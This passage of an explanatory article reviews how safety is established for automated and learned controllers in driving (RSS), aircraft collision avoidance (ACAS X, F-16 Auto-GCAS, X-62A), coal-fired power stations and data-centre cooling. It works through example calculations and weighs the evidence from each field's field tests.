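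If engineers make the more cautious assumption that the front car might brake at 10 m/s² and the rear car at only 4 m/s², the gap becomes about 45 metres. In city traffic another driver will soon move into a gap that long, and the car has to drop back again. Engineers therefore cannot choose $b_f$ by proof alone, because the choice depends partly on how much risk and delay the public will accept.

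RSS also depends more generally on how others drive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as a proposal that would produce zero accidents if *all* cars followed its rules. A car that follows them can still be hit by one that doesn't, so RSS provides only legal safety, which helps decide who is to blame but protects passengers less than the word "safety" suggests.

### Aircraft: a policy from a model

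Aviation provides the clearest example of a policy developed without trial and error in the air. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, assigned a score to each outcome, and had a computer work out the rules.

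The computation runs backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an instruction to climb carries a penalty of 10, because needless instructions disturb traffic and teach pilots to ignore the system. Each second, the other aircraft has a 30% chance of turning away by itself.

| Time left | Collision risk if the pilot climbs now | Risk if the pilot climbs a second later | Cost of climbing now | Cost of waiting |
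|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.01% | 0.02% | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0.7 × (10 + 2) = 8.4 |
| 12 seconds | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0.7 × (10 + 30) = 28 |

Under the best policy, the system waits at 20 seconds and alerts the pilot to climb at 12. The real computation covers a huge number of combinations of distance, speed and height, and stores the resulting costs in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current state from its sensors and looks up the costs.

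Because the table is finished before take-off, engineers can test it against millions of simulated encounters and analyse it formally. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues calculated the conditions under which each instruction is provably safe and compared them with a version of the ACAS X table. They found cases where the table's instruction did not meet those conditions. The separate check was useful because a policy can be optimal for its penalties and probabilities and still break a hard constraint.

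ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, needed a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table, which reduced the storage to under 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues examined these networks with Reluplex. The networks can differ from the table, so a check of the table does not cover them.

### A backup controller with a record

The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. The system is a backup controller that overrides a human pilot. Its computer repeatedly simulates an emergency recovery, rolling the wings level and pulling up at about 5 g, and compares the resulting path with a stored map of the terrain. When there is almost no time left to avoid the ground, the computer carries out the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

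The timing depends on how much height the jet loses before it levels out. A jet at 250 m/s that pulls up at 5 g follows a circle with a radius of about 1,600 metres, because roughly 1 g of the pull offsets gravity. It loses about 210 metres when pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 800 metres from a 60-degree dive, plus the height it loses while rolling.

The designers made the system act as late as possible, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Its priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, for example, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the diving jet up.

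This is strong evidence for backup controllers, because in such cases the flight recording shows an aircraft on course to hit the ground. The backup controller depends on an accurate terrain map and position. It also depends on climbing being nearly always safe, whereas no single treatment is that reliable for a patient in shock.

### Learned pilots and the rules for certifying them

ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017 for drones and later broadened to other aircraft, generalizes the Simplex architecture. The developer must provide strong evidence for the monitor, switch and backup controller, but can provide less for the neural network or other complex function that normally flies the aircraft.

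The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA tested learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning in simulation first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams made 21 test flights in that period and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and, according to DARPA, never had to switch the controller off during the dogfights.

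With 21 flights, the rule of three gives a failure rate of up to about 14% per flight, before accounting for all the software changes. The flights showed that a policy trained in simulation could control a real fighter, but they couldn't show that it was safe enough to fly without a pilot on board.

Civil aviation regulators accept much less than this. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates *learned* systems, which stay fixed after approval, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in service, and plans to start with low-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance the same year that covers models frozen before approval and leaves reinforcement learning for later. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, also starting with models trained offline on labelled examples.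 Under these documents, a cloned policy has a clearer route to approval than one trained by offline reinforcement learning, although both are fixed before use.

### Coal-fired power stations

Boilers and server rooms obey known physics too, but they have too many interacting parts to simulate accurately. Their operators do have years of logs, however. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used one to two years of logs from each power station to improve how the station burned coal. After processing, each state had 100 to 170 measurements and each action had 30 to 50 settings, such as air valve positions. Each dataset had one to two million rows, spaced 20 to 30 seconds apart.

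Their method learns a simulator from the logs and lets the policy practise in it, with two precautions. It adds small random errors to each simulated step and discards the step if the prediction changes a lot. If a remaining step looks unlike anything in the logs, the method reduces its reward:

$$\hat r\leftarrow\frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)}$$

where $p$ measures how common such a step is in the logs and $l$ is the threshold below which the penalty applies. With $\kappa=5$, a step that falls 0.4 below the threshold keeps a third of its reward. Safety limits, such as those on pressure and temperature, enter as a limit on expected cost, so the training doesn't guarantee that every step respects them.

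The researchers installed the system in four large power stations in China, where it displayed recommended settings and human operators made the changes. They ran six tests at two of the stations, each lasting from one to about two hours. The largest rise in combustion efficiency during each test was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%. A gain of half a point saves a 600-megawatt unit over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

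The evidence that the policy caused the efficiency gains is modest. Each test compared efficiency before and after the change, without a similar boiler running as usual for comparison, and the reported gain is the maximum reached. If the readings had independent random errors of 0.1 points, the highest of 60 would be about 0.23 points above the true value even with no improvement. Several other indicators of good combustion also improved, which makes a real gain more likely. Zhan and colleagues report safe operation at all four stations but don't give the number of violations. Operators could reject any setting they disliked, so the tests provide little evidence of how the policy would behave without them.

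### Cooling a data centre

In 2016 Google reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut data center cooling energy by 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the claim was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real use still lags behind the development of algorithms.

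The best evidence comes from *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Their policy directly controlled the fans and water valves of cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The cold aisles, which supply air to the servers, had to stay below 25°C. The training data were small, and narrow because conventional controllers had produced them. One room had about 180,000 rows from 20 months, and the other had about 140,000 from 15 months.

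The researchers started from TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to ordinary value maximisation. To get more out of the data, they trained one model to predict how the room changes from one step to the next and another to predict the same change in reverse, and penalised disagreement between the two. They justify this penalty by the time-reversal symmetry of physical laws. However, heat flow is a standard example of an irreversible process, so it is safer to regard the penalty as a consistency check. In their tests, the penalty reduced prediction errors and saved more energy.

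The reward included the temperature limit as a smooth penalty, $\ln(1+e^{T-25})$ for each sensor. The penalty is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C, so it discourages temperatures near the limit but does not rule out exceeding it. Before deployment, the team compared candidate policies with off-policy evaluation and inspected their proposed actions. It also averaged each command with the previous four to prevent sudden changes.

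The data centre's operator allowed control only in stages, and the other units stayed under their usual controllers. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Units under the policy | Room A | Room B | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% | – |
| 4 | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% | 14–18% |
| 6 | 3.6% | 5.1% | 16% |
| All (11 in Room A, 10 in Room B) | 3.4% | 4.9% | 20–21% |

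The researchers observed no temperature violations in 2,000 hours. If each hour is treated as independent, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that violations happen less than about once in 670 hours, or four weeks. A data centre would need a much longer record to rule out overheating once a year. The highest savings also come from short runs, 24 hours in Room A and 55 in Room B, compared with ordinary control on two days in May. The smaller savings have better support from a two-week run with four units, because two weeks of ordinary control followed it directly.

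The percentages cover only the units that blow air into the rooms, not the chillers or water pumps. Pump speed and water temperature stayed steady when the policy took over. The saving was about one percentage point relative to the servers' own consumption.

Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others only on a small test rig with 22 servers, because violations were unacceptable in the data centre. Under a stricter limit of 22°C, conservative Q-learning and an older cooling method let the cold aisle overheat in six-hour runs, while the new method did not.

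### Why some fields got further

Cooling is the easiest of these problems, because a room warms slowly and the old controller can take over again.

| Field | Model of the system | Safe fallback | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Poor | None that suits every patient | Thousands of patients, with reasons missing |
| Driving | Good for the car, weak for other people | Stopping, if the place is safe | Hundreds of millions of miles |
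| Aircraft | Very good | Climbing or levelling out | Less important, because the model is good |
| Power stations | Partial, learned from logs | The operators' usual settings | One to two million rows per station |
| Data-centre cooling | Partial, learned from logs | The old controller | Under 200,000 rows per room |
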